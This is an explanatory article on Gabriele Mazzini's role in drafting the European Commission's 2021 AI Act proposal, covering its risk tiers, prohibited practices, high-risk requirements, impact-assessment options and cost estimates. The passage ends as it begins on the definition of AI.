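# Gabriele Mazzini and the risk tiers of the 2021 AI Act proposal

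## Who is Gabriele Mazzini, and what did he help to draft?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It began as a draft published on 21 April 2021 by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission lawyer, designed the draft and led its writing. His idea was to match the strictness of the rules to the level of risk, and to judge that risk by what people use a system for. The draft had four tiers: banned uses, high-risk systems that had to meet set requirements before sale, systems that had to be disclosed to people as AI, and everything else, which carried no new duties. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then spent three years changing the text, so the 2021 proposal differs from the Act as adopted. Mazzini had a much larger part in the proposal than in the adopted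 Act.

### The route to the work

Mazzini holds a law degree from the Catholic University in Milan, a doctorate in criminal law from Pavia and a master's from Harvard. He worked at the EU's Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the Parliament's legal service from 2004 to 2009, according to a biography from his Commission years, European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*. He then moved to the United States, where he stayed until 2017. For five of those years he worked for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa founded by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. According to EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*, he was its associate general counsel, and he also helped New York start-ups working on emergency communications and energy.

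Mazzini traces his interest in technology policy to the African projects, where he saw technical fixes improve people's lives. He has also said that his varied legal jobs prepared him for AI. In *The EU's AI Act*, a Brave podcast interview from the months before the law's final approval, he listed work in criminal law, EU institutional law, fisheries, agriculture, contracts, corporate governance and intellectual property. AI touches nearly every field that has its own legislation, so a lawyer who had moved between fields had some advantage over a specialist.

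When Mazzini joined the Commission in August 2017, officials there were thinking more about data and connected devices than about AI. He first worked on liability, or who pays when a robot or a connected device causes harm. He told Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024) that this post was in a different department from the one that later ran the AI Act, and that the question there was whether the EU's liability rules needed to change. Over several months of weekends he read about related areas of law (privacy, fundamental rights, product safety, consumer protection), and in 2018 he wrote a long paper on AI and EU law. He became convinced that rules for a single sector would not be enough. EU lawyers call the alternative a horizontal law, meaning one law for all sectors instead of separate laws for banks, hospitals and so on.

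The 2021 proposal relied mostly on checks before a system reaches anyone, unlike liability law, which applies after an accident. Mazzini later described that choice as a European habit. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, he told the business-school professor Sampsa Samila that companies in the United States move faster and the courts deal with the damage, whereas Europeans prefer to prevent harm early and accept that this may mean less innovation.

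The decision to legislate came from Mazzini's superiors. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in 2019, had promised in her political guidelines a law on the human and ethical implications of AI. In 2018, the Commission had convened an expert group of 52 people from industry, universities and civil society, who wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In February 2020, it published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options and invites comment. Mazzini helped write it. The public consultation ran until 14 June 2020, and the Commission then drafted the law.

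### Two weeks at home

The account of how the structure came about is Mazzini's own. He told Brave that he shut himself in at home for about two weeks and "conceptualized the whole architecture". Colleagues inside the Commission then examined whether the concepts held up. After that, Mazzini divided the writing between himself and a couple of colleagues, and he was responsible for keeping the whole text consistent.

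Two weeks is less surprising for a law of this size given how much material already existed. The Commission had its White Paper and four months of responses to it. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the commentary that accompanies the proposal, traces the requirements for high-risk systems back to the expert group's ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The legal procedure came from existing product law. Mazzini's own part in those two weeks was plausibly to decide which of these parts to use and in what order a company would meet them. He has said that he began with many misconceptions about AI, and that engineers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, corrected them.

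The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, met to discuss the proposal's assessment on 16 December 2020 and gave a negative opinion. Officials substantially revised the assessment, and the board issued a positive opinion on 21 March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal. According to the European Commission's *Decision-making process in the Commission*, any draft law also goes to all the relevant departments for comment before it reaches the commissioners. The commissioners decided on this one by oral procedure, in which they debate politically sensitive files in person.

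The Commission is legally the author of the proposal, so the usual label for Mazzini, "architect and lead author", needs some care. The Commission's members decide collectively and, under the European Commission's *Working methods* (2019), are "equally accountable" for their decisions. EUR-Lex's official file, *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, lists the commissioner Thierry Breton as the leading person and the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology as the leading service. Mazzini, a team leader in that directorate-general, could propose and defend a structure but could not adopt it.

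The wording of the credit has also changed over time. The biography from his Commission years says he "designed and co-drafted the proposal". OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini*, from after he left, says he "designed and led the drafting of the Commission proposal". The EY profile calls him architect and lead author of the Act itself. The first two descriptions fit his own account, but the third is too generous because the Act as adopted contains a good deal that he never proposed. Mathilde Androuët, a member of the European Parliament, got it about right in her written question *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which calls him lead author "at the Commission of the proposal".

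### From proposal to law

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text. The Council and the directly elected Parliament each examine it and may amend it, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same wording. The procedure allows up to three rounds, called readings, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. For American listeners, Mazzini compared the Parliament and the Council to the House and the Senate, and described the Commission as the body that starts the process and then helps the other two find a compromise.

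For the AI Act this took a little over three years. In the Council, national experts reviewed the text first, then ambassadors handled the harder political points. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and the Parliament voted on its amendments on 14 June 2023. By then ChatGPT had appeared, which in Mazzini's words "made things much more complicated". Negotiators from the two bodies met with the Commission in trilogues, informal three-way meetings where most of the bargaining takes place, and Mazzini continued to advise them. They reached a political agreement that the Commission welcomed on 9 December 2023 (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

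A trilogue deal has no legal force until each institution formally approves it, and for some weeks it seemed that Germany, France and Italy might block this one. That worry ended on 2 February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors voted for the compromise text, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Parliament approved the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, without a second reading. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 13 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties were to start later.

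Some well-known parts of the Act date from these negotiations. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and have no single intended use. It also did not ban emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. Mazzini told Rhys Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that the ban came from the Parliament. Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, the month the Act was published. SHIFT's podcast interview *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024) links his departure to his worries about the law.

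### The model: how the EU regulates a toy

The drafters adapted the system that the EU already used for physical products such as machinery, medical devices and toys, rather than designing a new kind of law for AI. Officials call this system the New Legislative Framework.

Suppose a company wants to sell a stuffed rabbit for toddlers. It starts by declaring what the rabbit is for. This declared use is the product's intended purpose, and it determines which law applies. The same rabbit, sold to adult collectors as an ornament, would not have to satisfy the rules for toys.

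That law contains essential requirements, which specify a result, for instance that a small child must not choke on a loose part, and leave the method to the manufacturer. The Commission took the same approach in the new machinery rules it proposed on the same day as the AI Act. AIhub's *European Commission proposes new rules and actions for artificial intelligence* (2021) describes their health and safety requirements "without prescribing any specific technical solution".

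A requirement as broad as "must not choke a child" is hard to design for. Harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail, such as how hard to pull on the toy rabbit's eye in a test and for how long. Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but authorities presume that one that does has met the matching legal requirement, so most companies find this the cheapest option. A company that prefers its own method has to show that the method works.

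The product then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that it meets the requirements. The manufacturer may do this itself for some products and keep the paperwork, but for others an independent testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, has to do it. Once the rabbit passes, the company puts the CE mark on it and may sell it in every member state. Governments may not then keep it out by adding their own safety rules on the same points, but inspectors can still remove it from sale if it turns out to be dangerous.

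This last step explains much of why the Commission liked the model. The 2021 proposal's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that keep the single market working. Some governments were already considering national AI rules, and the Commission feared that a system lawful in one country would have to be rebuilt for another.

In the 2021 proposal, the AI equivalent of the manufacturer is the provider, meaning any person, company or public body that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and plans to market it or start using it under its own name or brand. It does not matter whether the provider charges for the system. The user is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer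 who runs it is the user. The applicants are neither, although the ranking affects them most. The Act as adopted replaces "user" with "deployer", which is clearer, and its Article 3 extends "provider" to those who develop general-purpose AI models.

The proposal defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. Because sales material is included, a firm cannot advertise a program for screening job applicants and then disown that use in the manual. The drafters also defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers predictable uses of a system other than its stated purpose.

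The model also made the manufacturer responsible for the whole product, including parts bought from others. A toy company, for example, buys thread and stuffing from suppliers but remains responsible for the finished toy. Mazzini explained the proposal to Brave in the same way, saying that a manufacturer could take components from anywhere, open source or not, and was "ultimately responsible for final compliance". On this view, a language model inside a larger product was another component.

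Toy law mostly protects children from physical harm, but the proposal applied the same procedure to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, where it fit less well. It is much easier to write a standard for how firmly a toy rabbit's eye must be attached than for how fairly a program must rank job applicants.

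## How did the proposal decide which rules an AI system had to meet?

On 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission published its proposal, Mazzini presented it at a webinar. One slide in his *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out the four tiers with the footnote "Not mutually exclusive". In the legal text, the tiers are separate tests, and a system that meets one may also meet another, although people tend to assume that each system belongs to only one tier.

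The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sets out the tests. They applied only to software that counted as AI, which Annex I defined broadly by technique to include machine learning, logic-based programs such as expert systems, and statistical and search methods. The proposal excluded systems for exclusively military purposes. For other AI systems, the rules depended almost entirely on the intended purpose. The Act as adopted renumbers many of the articles and annexes. For instance, the ban on live identification by police was Article 5(1)(d) in the proposal and is Article 5(1)(h) in the European Commission's current guidance.

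### Prohibited practices

A provider had to check Article 5 first, because testing and paperwork could not make a prohibited practice lawful. The article contained four bans.

Two of the proposal's bans concerned manipulation. One covered systems that distort a person's behaviour using subliminal techniques, which the person cannot consciously perceive. The other covered systems that distort behaviour by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, even if the technique is visible. Both bans applied only if the distortion caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. Kilian Gross, an official in Mazzini's directorate-general, explained the article to the member states' delegates in September 2021. According to Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, the harm did not have to be intended, and a commercial motive was enough. Examples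 included a video game whose interface reacts to players in real time and keeps them playing until they lose sleep, and a children's app with gambling-like random rewards.

The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, doubted that these bans would have much practical effect. In a briefing, Mazzini had given the examples of an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel too long and a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous games, and they thought both bordered on fantasy. They objected more seriously to the harm condition. Manipulation often does its damage gradually, without any single event serious enough to prove, and few sellers would admit that they meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Gross's slides do allow for harm that builds up over time, but a court would apply the article itself, which does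 not mention cumulative harm.

The third ban covered social scoring by public authorities, or by companies acting for them. It applied where an authority rated people's trustworthiness over time, using their social behaviour or personality, and the score led to bad treatment. The treatment also had to occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person had done. In one of Gross's examples, a tax office chooses whom to inspect for fraud partly from details of private life it has scraped from social networks. The ban did not cover a bank that scored customers for its own purposes.

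Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the idea of an unrelated setting hard to apply. Credit card records and welfare payments both involve money, so an authority could argue that they are related. It could also claim that the score was never decisive. Gross answered that the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, which seems a fair reading of the words "leading to".

The last ban, and the only one with exceptions, concerned law enforcement. Police could not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, and each of those terms narrowed the ban. Biometric identification compares a person's physical data, such as an image of the face, with a database to find out who the person is. It is remote if it works at a distance and the operator does not know beforehand whether the person will be there. Real time means without significant delay. Publicly accessible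 spaces include streets, shops and cinemas, whoever owns them, but not websites. Police could still use such a system where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting a suspect in one of the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

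Even then, the member state had to allow such uses in its own law, and a judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each one, in advance unless the case was urgent. The ban covered only use, so a company could still sell the equipment. A company that broke any part of Article 5 could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

### Two routes to high risk

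Article 6 then determined whether a system was high-risk. It could become so through the product it belonged to or through its use.

The product route covered AI systems that met two conditions. First, the system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex II, or be such a product itself. Second, that law had to require a third party to assess the product before sale. If the manufacturer could do the whole assessment alone, the AI inside was not high-risk by this route, even if people's safety depended on it. The AI's risk label could also differ from the product's label under product law. Medical device law requires outside assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, so the AI in a medium-risk device could be high-risk.

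The rules for AI in a regulated product depended on which section of Annex II listed the law covering that product. Section A listed twelve laws, including those on toys, machinery, lifts and medical devices. The AI requirements applied in full to products under these laws, and whoever already assessed the product would check them in the same procedure. Section B listed the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, which have their own approval systems. Only Article 84 of the proposal, on the Commission's periodic reviews, applied to these products. Manufacturers had no direct duties under the proposal, but the Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under the Section B laws.

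*The landscape of facial processing applications* (Hupont, Tolan and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, contains an example where the difference matters. It suggests that a camera system that detects a drowsy driver could be high-risk as a safety component of a car. That is correct under Article 6, but the classification would have had little effect on car makers until the Commission changed the rules for cars.

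The other route was Annex III, a list of uses that mostly threatened fundamental rights. The European Commission sorted them into eight areas:

| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people remotely, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets a place at a school or college |
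| Employment and management of workers | Screening job applications |
| Essential private and public services | Assessing whether a person is creditworthy |
| Law enforcement | Assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a court research the law and apply it to the facts |

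A system in one of these areas was high-risk only if it had a use listed under that area. The heading of the first area mentions categorisation, for example, but its only listed use was identification. The proposal's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, expressly excluded programs that remove names from court judgments, even though they are used in the justice system. Credit scoring had an exception for small providers that built a system for their own use. Otherwise, a system with a listed use was automatically high-risk, and a provider could not avoid this by showing, for example, that its hiring program was unusually fair.

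### Requirements and checks

A high-risk system had to have:

- a risk management process that ran throughout its life and covered foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose;
- training, validation and testing data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete";
- technical documentation, which the provider had to write before sale and keep up to date;
- automatic logs of its operation;
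- instructions that told the user about its purpose, accuracy and limitations;
- human oversight, so that a person could understand its output, overrule it and stop it;
- an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The data requirement was the most demanding, because hardly any large dataset is free of errors. The recitals softened it to data that was "sufficiently" relevant in view of the system's purpose, but the article did not contain that word. Breaching the data requirement carried the same maximum fine as a prohibited practice, while the maximum for the other requirements was €20 million or 4% of turnover. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, with perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

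For most Annex III systems, the provider carried out the conformity assessment itself. It then signed a declaration, attached the CE mark and registered the system in a public EU database. The European Commission chose self-assessment because it thought expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and it kept the power to require outside assessment later.

The proposal's explanatory memorandum and recitals refer to third-party assessment for remote biometric identification, but Article 43 was less strict. A provider that had fully applied harmonised standards could choose to check its own system. It had to involve a notified body only if it had not done so or if no standards existed. Once the standards were ready, hardly any Annex III system would have needed an outside check before sale. Much of the enforcement would have depended on inspectors checking systems after sale, who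 could demand the provider's datasets and, if necessary, its source code.

### How the list could grow

The drafters knew that a fixed list of uses would become outdated. Article 7 therefore let the Commission add uses to the list in Annex III by delegated act. Under this faster procedure, the Commission changes part of a law, and the Parliament or the Council has three months to object, which can be extended by another three. Article 84 required the Commission to review the list every year.

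The new use had to lie within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk had to be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list, considering both how severe the harm would be and how likely it was. The Commission had to weigh these criteria:

- the system's intended purpose;
- how widely people used it, or were likely to;
- whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, according to reports to national authorities;
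- how intense the harm could be and how many people it could reach;
- how far people depended on the result, particularly if they could not opt out;
- how vulnerable they were in relation to the user, for example because of age or an imbalance of power;
- how easily someone could reverse the outcome;
- how well existing EU law already prevented the harm or gave people redress.

This method suited new uses within the eight areas. If employers found another way to judge their staff with AI, the Commission could add it to the list fairly quickly. It could not do the same for a program that recommends videos to teenagers, however much harm the program did, because entertainment was not one of the areas. Adding a ninth area or a fifth prohibited practice would have required a new law from the Parliament and the Council. Article 7 also let the Commission add uses but not remove them.

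### Disclosure, and everything else

Article 52 dealt with deception. Providers of systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, had to design them so that people knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. Anyone using a system to recognise emotions, or to sort people by traits such as age or ethnic origin from their biometric data, had to tell the people exposed to it. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic but false image, recording or video, had to disclose that it was artificial. The article made exceptions for some police work and, for deepfakes, for free expression and the arts.

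These duties had gaps. The deepfake rule did not cover written text, and it bound only professional users, so a private individual who made a deepfake as a joke did not have to label it.

A system that met none of these tests had no new obligations. Under Article 69, the Commission and the member states were to encourage voluntary codes of conduct, in which providers could commit to some or all of the high-risk requirements, or to other goals such as accessibility and environmental sustainability. Existing law on data protection, consumer rights and product safety still applied.

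Article 52 is also why some sources count three levels of risk and others four. The proposal's explanatory memorandum has three: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. Mazzini's slide splits the lowest level into "transparency" risk and minimal or no risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also use four levels, as do Hupont and colleagues. Four levels are more practical for a company that wants to know its duties, but three fit the legal logic slightly better, because the disclosure duties applied whether or not a system was high-risk and so did not mark a level between high and minimal risk.

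### Face analysis in all four tiers

The same face-analysis software can serve very different purposes, and Gross's slides place biometric systems in every tier.

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner compares one face with one stored image, which engineers call verification. It fell into the lowest tier because it does not identify people remotely, infer their emotions or sort them into categories.

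Under the proposal, a shop that used a camera to judge from customers' faces whether they were pleased had to tell them the system was in use, because the software counted as an emotion recognition system. If police used similar software as a lie detector, the system was also high-risk, because Annex III listed that use. The police still had to tell people about it, because the police exception covered biometric categorisation but not emotion recognition.

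Under the proposal, software that identifies people at a distance was high-risk whoever used it. Gross gives the example of the Danish football club Brøndby, which scans faces outside its stadium to find people it has banned. Although this happens live and in public, the club is not a law enforcement authority, so the ban in Article 5 did not apply. The ban also did not cover police who search recorded footage for offenders after a riot, because that identification is not live. European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021) notes that French police already worked this way, and that a man they had identified after a burglary in Lyon challenged the method in court in 2019 and lost. Software for searching recordings would have had to meet the same requirements before sale as software for live use. For both kinds of software, two people would have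 had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

The meaning of "remote" was less clear. Another set of slides, the European Commission's *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, treats checks at automated border gates as out of scope, which makes sense because the traveller cooperates. It also excludes Clearview, a service that matches faces against pictures from social media. That exclusion is harder to reconcile with the definition, since the people in those pictures do not cooperate.

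The proposal prohibited police from comparing every face in a town square with their database as people walked past. They could do this with a judge's permission to look for a kidnapped child, but the facial recognition system still had to meet all the high-risk requirements.

Because the rules depended on a system's purpose, nobody could classify an algorithm without knowing what it would be used for. Hupont and colleagues searched ten years of research on face processing and found 37,194 papers, of which only 211 described a specific application. The rest gave no specific use on which to base a classification.

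### A job-interview chatbot in two tiers

Suppose a firm sells a chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them for an employer. Article 5 does not apply because the chatbot does not manipulate anyone. The chatbot is not a safety component of a product, but it is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, including "evaluating candidates in the course of interviews or tests". It also falls under Article 52 because it talks to people. The firm has to meet both sets of requirements, since Article 52 states that its duties leave the high-risk requirements unaffected.

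The firm would have to examine its training data for bias, document and test the system, and give the employer's staff a way to overrule a ranking. It would then have to carry out its own assessment of the chatbot, register it, and make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine. The employer would have to follow the instructions, monitor the results and keep any logs it controlled. If the chatbot used video and read applicants' emotions, the employer would also have to tell them so. But the information about accuracy and limitations would go to the employer, as the user. Applicants could look the system up in the public database, but the proposal gave them no right to an explanation of their ranking.

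If the firm sold the same chatbot only to answer questions about office hours and parking, Article 52 alone would apply. But an employer might buy that version and start ranking applicants with it. Under Article 28, a user who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system took over the provider's duties, but this chatbot was not high-risk when the employer bought it. The employer might still count as a provider for putting a high-risk system into service under its own name, though the article was unclear on this.

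## Why did the drafters regulate uses of AI instead of the technology?

A new purpose was enough to move the interview chatbot from disclosure duties alone to the full high-risk requirements, even if its code stayed the same. This follows from three choices that usually go together under the name "risk-based approach". The drafters attached duties to uses of AI, graded those duties by risk, and wrote one law for all sectors. A legislator could make any of these choices without the other two. For example, a law on AI models could have risk tiers, and a law on medical AI alone could still regulate by use.

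Mazzini explained his reasons in talks and interviews in 2024, three years after the proposal, when rules for models had become controversial. He may have simplified his reasons in hindsight, but his account matches the documents the Commission published in 2021 on most points.

### Uses or technology

Mazzini's reasoning is that AI has benefits and risks, and which of them people get depends on how they use it. Rules for the technology itself would burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. In Geneva on 29 April 2024, he told diplomats and business people that the main idea to take away was the risk-based approach, which starts from not regulating the technology as such (automatic transcript in Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act*, 2024). Earlier that year he had told Brave that the Commission was regulating "not the technology per se, but the use of the technology". In November 2024 he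 told Aurora Live that regulating AI as such "did not make sense" to him from the beginning.

His view that the maker of a finished product answers for all its components fits this choice. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compared ways of regulating AI, adds what is probably the best argument for looking at the finished product. If a provider certifies a system for a specific purpose, someone can verify how well it performs. An examiner can measure how often a program misreads X-rays, but can't count the errors of a component that might end up in a scanner or a video game, because the component has no set task yet. The drawback is that the last firm in the chain answers for parts it may be unable to inspect.

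Mazzini's colleague Gross sorted biometric systems on the same principle. The European Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that classification depended on both a system's function and "the specific purpose and modalities for which that system is used".

The Commission never really tested its choice to regulate uses against an alternative, because none of the options in the Impact Assessment was a law about particular techniques or models. The closest option would have imposed the same duties on all AI, but it too would have applied them to finished systems.

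Mazzini mostly credits durability to features other than the focus on uses, such as the Commission's power to update the list of high-risk uses. He told Brave that the law should not try to match the pace of technology, and that the drafters had built in some flexibility, which had its limits. The podcast's host inferred that a law that was too technical would soon be out of date, then moved on to another question. Mazzini did not quite tell Brave that rules about uses last longer than rules about technology. He came closer to that idea with Aurora Live, when he listed the later rules for foundation models among the changes that did not help the Act to last.

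The general wording of the requirements is another of those features. Mazzini said in Geneva that the drafters kept them abstract on purpose and left the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise more quickly than legislators can revise a law. He told Samila in the summer of 2024 that this lets engineers keep developing new solutions. Officials had argued the same in the Impact Assessment. As a result, a company cannot learn from the law alone how accurate its system has to be. Mazzini accepted part of this criticism in Geneva, saying that some of the vagueness was deliberate but too much came from the negotiations. He also said that applying product law to software was new, and that the drafters knew it would be hard to implement. The Commission therefore asked the standards bodies to start work before the Parliament and the Council had adopted the law.

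### Tiers or one rule for all

Mazzini told Aurora Live that treating all uses of AI alike did not seem justified, even among those that deserved regulation. In Geneva he said that the choice between a ban and the high-risk requirements depended on a use's benefits. He argued that society does not need AI at all for the banned uses, whereas an AI medical device or a program that assesses loan applications does some good, so the law should control its risks and let people keep the benefits. The tiers therefore involve a judgement about usefulness as well as danger. Mazzini also told Aurora Live that the number of tiers was not "carved in stone" and that the drafters could have arranged them differently.

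The public gave this idea more qualified support than the Commission suggested. The consultation on the White Paper drew 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals, 352 from businesses and their associations, and 152 from universities and research institutions. According to the explanatory memorandum, most respondents explicitly favoured a risk-based approach. But on the question that mattered most for the design, whether to limit the new requirements to high-risk AI, only 42.5% were in favour and 30.6% had doubts, according to the Impact Assessment. The two statements may rest on different questions.

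Opinion also differed between interest groups. Among small and medium-sized businesses, 51% wanted to limit the requirements to high-risk uses and 21% did not. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it, and some warned that it could create loopholes. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) acknowledges that citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree with the approach it recommends.

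The drafters then had to decide how to tell high-risk uses from the rest. The White Paper had proposed treating an application as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. The Parliament wanted something similar in October 2020, with a closed list of sectors that included healthcare, transport, energy, finance and employment. The Commission dropped the sector test because it misclassified some applications. A program that manages documents for a court is harmless even though it belongs to a sensitive sector, and an application can be dangerous in a sector that nobody considers risky. The eight areas in Annex III are a remnant of the sector test.

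Officials also considered letting each provider judge its own risk against general criteria. They conceded that this would be more dynamic and might catch dangerous uses that a list would miss because its drafters had not thought of them. They rejected it because companies would not know whether the law applied to them and would have to spend money finding out.

To draw up the list, officials started with 132 uses of AI from a draft report by the International Organization for Standardization and added others from the consultation and the Parliament. They left out some that the Parliament wanted, such as algorithmic trading, which already had detailed rules, and uses in election campaigns, which they expected other laws to cover. They admitted that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce because nobody collected it systematically. They therefore relied largely on judgement about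 which harms were likely.

### One law or many

Mazzini gave Brave two reasons for a horizontal law. He said that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that without such a law a developer in the single market might face different rules in Germany, France and Italy.

In Geneva he called the result "full harmonisation", which means that member states may not add requirements for AI systems, with some exceptions. Officials wrote in the Impact Assessment that systems outside the high-risk category would in principle be shielded from national rules as well. By leaving a use in the lowest tier, the proposal therefore also made it harder for a national parliament to regulate that use later.

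Mazzini told Brave that some stakeholders preferred separate laws for each sector, and respondents to the consultation wanted the Commission to assess risks sector by sector and case by case. The EU already had special rules for drones and for trading algorithms. Such rules can fit their setting closely, and officials accepted that they would be cost-effective.

Officials objected that each sector might define AI differently, that one system might fall under several inconsistent laws, and that revising so many laws would take a long and unpredictable time. Legislators would also tend to act only after a problem had appeared. These are good reasons, but the proposal followed them only in part. It was a horizontal law that contained a good deal of sectoral law, with separate treatment of cars, aircraft and trains. After leaving the Commission, Mazzini told Spence that the Act is "perhaps too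 broad".

### The five options and their costs

The Impact Assessment compared five options, numbered 1, 2, 3, 3+ and 4. The costs are officials' estimates of the maximum for the whole EU by 2025, excluding what users would spend on human oversight.

| Option | Cost of compliance | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, all of it voluntary | None |
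| 2: separate rules for particular sectors and uses | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 3: one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+: the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | As option 3, with voluntary spending that could bring the total to €3 billion | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4: one law with binding requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

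The Commission chose option 3+, which concentrated the costs of regulation on the systems that people had most reason to distrust. Officials doubted that a voluntary label would achieve much, since the companies most in need of checking could decline to take part and national governments would probably legislate anyway. They also thought a law for all AI would impose costs where it achieved little. A factory that uses AI to schedule its own machines, for example, does not depend on public trust in the way a hospital does. Mazzini also linked safety to sales when he told EY in an interview that people will adopt a technology if they can trust it not to harm them.

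The "plus", which covered AI that was not high-risk, was a smaller decision. About half of the respondents to the consultation thought a voluntary label would be useful for such AI, and ministries from 14 member states had asked for a European label. The Commission nevertheless preferred codes of conduct, which industry would write and run without needing the Commission's approval.

The cost figures are less reliable than they look. Officials started with a high forecast of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025. They put the cost of compliance at 4–5% of investment, although their own figures for an average system come to about 4% at most. On that basis, compliance would cost roughly €3 billion if every system had to comply. They then assumed that only 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which reduced the total to between €100 million and €500 million.

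Almost all the difference between options 3 and 4 therefore comes from that last percentage, which officials did not measure. They reasoned that the high-risk category should be small because it was meant for exceptional circumstances. They also admitted that they could not estimate the costs precisely, because legislators had not yet settled the list. If 40% of applications had been high-risk, the same method would have put the cost at about €1.2 billion. Option 3 would still have been cheaper than option 4, but much harder to describe as narrowly targeted.

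### The Scrutiny Board's objections

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version of the assessment, which it received in November 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) gives reasons that concern the evidence more than the idea of regulating by use. The board found that officials had concentrated on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. It wanted a firm justification for the four prohibited practices and for the list of high-risk systems. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that the Commission itself described as complex, changeable and unpredictable. It also asked how a list that kept changing could give companies legal certainty. Other objections concerned the costs for small firms and the unclear relation to the planned rules on liability.

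The published assessment addresses most of these points. Its table lists alternatives that officials considered and rejected, such as bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control. Officials argued that AI could be useful in those settings if it met the high-risk requirements. On legal certainty, they promised that any change to the list would follow a public consultation and a new impact assessment, and that companies would have time to adapt. The assessment is weaker on reliable identification, because the officials' criteria for judging risk do not make an unpredictable system predictable.

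In its second opinion, the board noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", especially in the content of the options and the relation to other laws. It approved the assessment but still objected that officials had neither clearly justified the cost figures nor given their sources, and that it was hard to judge whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market. According to the published version, the figures come from an outside study, and the planned help for small firms would not fully offset their costs. The average firm with fewer than ten employees produces about €69,000 of value a year, according to the assessment, so complying for a single high-risk system would cost roughly a tenth of that.

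Another limit is that the tables attached to the opinion give figures for the costs to businesses and the extra staff for public authorities, but none for the benefits. Officials marked the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", which is reasonable because nobody can put a sensible price on an avoided act of discrimination. As a result, the calculations could show that option 3+ was cheaper than a law for all AI, but not that it was worth its cost.

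### A law about uses still has to define AI

Although the drafters chose to regulate uses of AI, they still had to define the technology. Mazzini told Samila that even experts do not agree on "what is and isn't AI", but that a law needs a yes-or-no answer. He started from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted in 2019, because countries outside the EU had already accepted it. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Mazzini said in Geneva that the OECD had written the definition for a policy document and that it was not precise enough for a law.

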